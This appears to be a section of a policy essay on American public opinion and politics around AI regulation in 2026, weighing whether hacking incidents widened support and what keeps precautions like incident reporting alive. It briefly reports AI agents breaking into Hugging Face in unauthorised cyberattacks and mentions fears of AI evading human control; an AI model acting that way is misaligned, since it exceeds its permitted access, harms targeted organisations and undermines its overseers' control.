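People respond more strongly to the parts of AI they can see. In February and March 2026, 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows that opposition then rose in every age group, including from 41 to 57 percent among people aged 65 or over. Voters also see electricity costs on their monthly bills. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak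 one about those costs.

### Whether the hacking incidents widened support

The cyber incidents of 2026 are the closest AI has come to a salient event, so they offer a rough test of whether a warning in one area creates support for precaution in others. Polls can't settle the question because support for regulation was already widespread. Most Americans favoured AI regulation and independent testing in 2025, according to Gallup. In February and March 2026, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026)).

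The share of people who told Navigator Research they wanted more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, sampling error could account for around four of those points. Worries about jobs and electricity could explain the rest just as well as hacking could. A better test would be to ask people the same questions before and after an incident, with separate questions about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

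Politicians' responses are somewhat better evidence of a wider effect. After the Hugging Face breach, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on kill switches and broader incident reporting, which go well beyond cybersecurity. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) connects unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models with fears that AI could evade human control altogether. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, and their senators were already debating in November how to regulate AI quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

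The incidents seem to have widened what politicians are willing to discuss, but by early December they had not produced a broader federal law. Much may depend on how officials describe them. The Hugging Face breach can accurately be described as a failure of network security, which calls for better passwords and faster repairs, or as a failure to control AI agents, which also supports independent testing and reports of near misses. The security remedies alone would require much less of AI developers.

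### What might make precaution last

The three historical cases suggest that several features help a precaution survive, but they are too few to establish how much each feature matters. The table compares two of the cases with a duty to report AI incidents.

| | Asteroid search | Pandemic preparedness | AI incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Tens of millions of dollars a year in the early 2010s | Hundreds of millions a year for one grant alone | Probably low, for companies and officials |
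| Everyday benefits | Astronomical discoveries | Better responses to ordinary outbreaks | Reports of fraud and faulty software |
| Legal mandate | Numerical targets set by Congress | Laws that leave funding to yearly decisions | State laws, but no federal one |
| Groups with a stake | Astronomers and spacecraft builders | Health departments and vaccine companies | Auditors, security firms and safety groups |
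| Visible progress | A count of asteroids found | Hard to measure between outbreaks | Reports received and faults repaired |

Low cost seems to matter most to whether a precautionary programme lasts, because legislators looking for savings have little to gain by cutting a small one. But a small programme is also easy to abolish without anyone noticing. In the late 1990s, the federal programme Project Impact gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. Participants valued it, and Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party did 1.9 percent better in counties that received the grants, although other differences between the counties could explain that. The next administration still cancelled it in 2001, on the day an earthquake struck one of the regions it had helped to prepare.

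Everyday benefits are the best answer to the problem of invisible success, because they give voters and companies something in return even if no catastrophe occurs. An AI testing institute that helps hospitals find security flaws has grateful users even if no model ever escapes human control. But the institute may drift towards the work its users appreciate and neglect the rare danger that justified it. The benefits also need to reach particular people, since shared relief won no more votes than shared preparedness.

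A legal mandate prevents a precaution from lapsing just because officials have lost interest, but it doesn't guarantee enough money, as the missed asteroid target illustrates. A legislature could fund AI testing with a fee on frontier developers so that testing wouldn't have to compete for money every year. However, an agency that depended on the fee might hesitate to recommend anything that would shrink the industry.

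Groups that benefit from a precaution will defend it after the public stops paying attention, but like Yandle's bootleggers, they will do so whether or not it works. According to Navigator Research, Americans trust independent experts to regulate AI more than they trust the government or the industry, so a body independent of both might keep public support longer. Its budget should not grow with the amount of danger it reports.

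Scheduled reviews can show that a precaution is working when no disaster has occurred. Reviewers can report how many dangerous faults testers found and developers repaired, much as NASA counts asteroids. These counts are far better evidence than the absence of a disaster, which would take centuries to become convincing in the example above. But reviews also give opponents regular opportunities to end the precaution, and reviewers who look only for disasters will usually find none and conclude that the precaution was unnecessary.

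### Whether a precaution that voters would not renew should lapse

All these features protect a policy from changes in public opinion, which is odd in a democracy. If voters have lived with a precaution for ten years and would rather spend the money on hospitals, perhaps the precaution should end. Experts can be wrong about a danger, and other people bear most of the consequences of their mistakes. This objection is particularly strong for restrictions, such as a licence that keeps useful models from the public, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the state needs reasons its citizens can accept.

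But a policy can lapse without voters rejecting it. Two-thirds of Americans want more AI regulation, but few of them vote on it, so if a law expired while voters were focused on another issue, such as petrol prices, that would be very weak evidence of what they wanted. Healy and Malhotra's estimates also suggest that voters can end up worse off by their own standards. Spending another dollar per person on preparedness would have cost about $291 million and prevented over $4 billion of damage, though it would probably have prevented somewhat less if the best projects had already been funded.

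Some of the people at risk can't vote. Children would live longest with an irreversible mistake, and an AI catastrophe that began in one country could kill people in others. This is a reason to give a precaution more protection than public opinion alone would give it, but it doesn't justify preventing voters from ever changing it, since children and foreigners would also lose the benefits of the AI that a bad precaution held back.

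Letting restrictions expire early while reporting duties continue helps against capture and would also respect both concerns. Before voting to renew a restriction or repeal a duty, legislators would have to publish what the measure had cost and what it had found. Voters could still end a reporting duty they disliked, but someone would have to propose the repeal, defend it and vote for it on the record.
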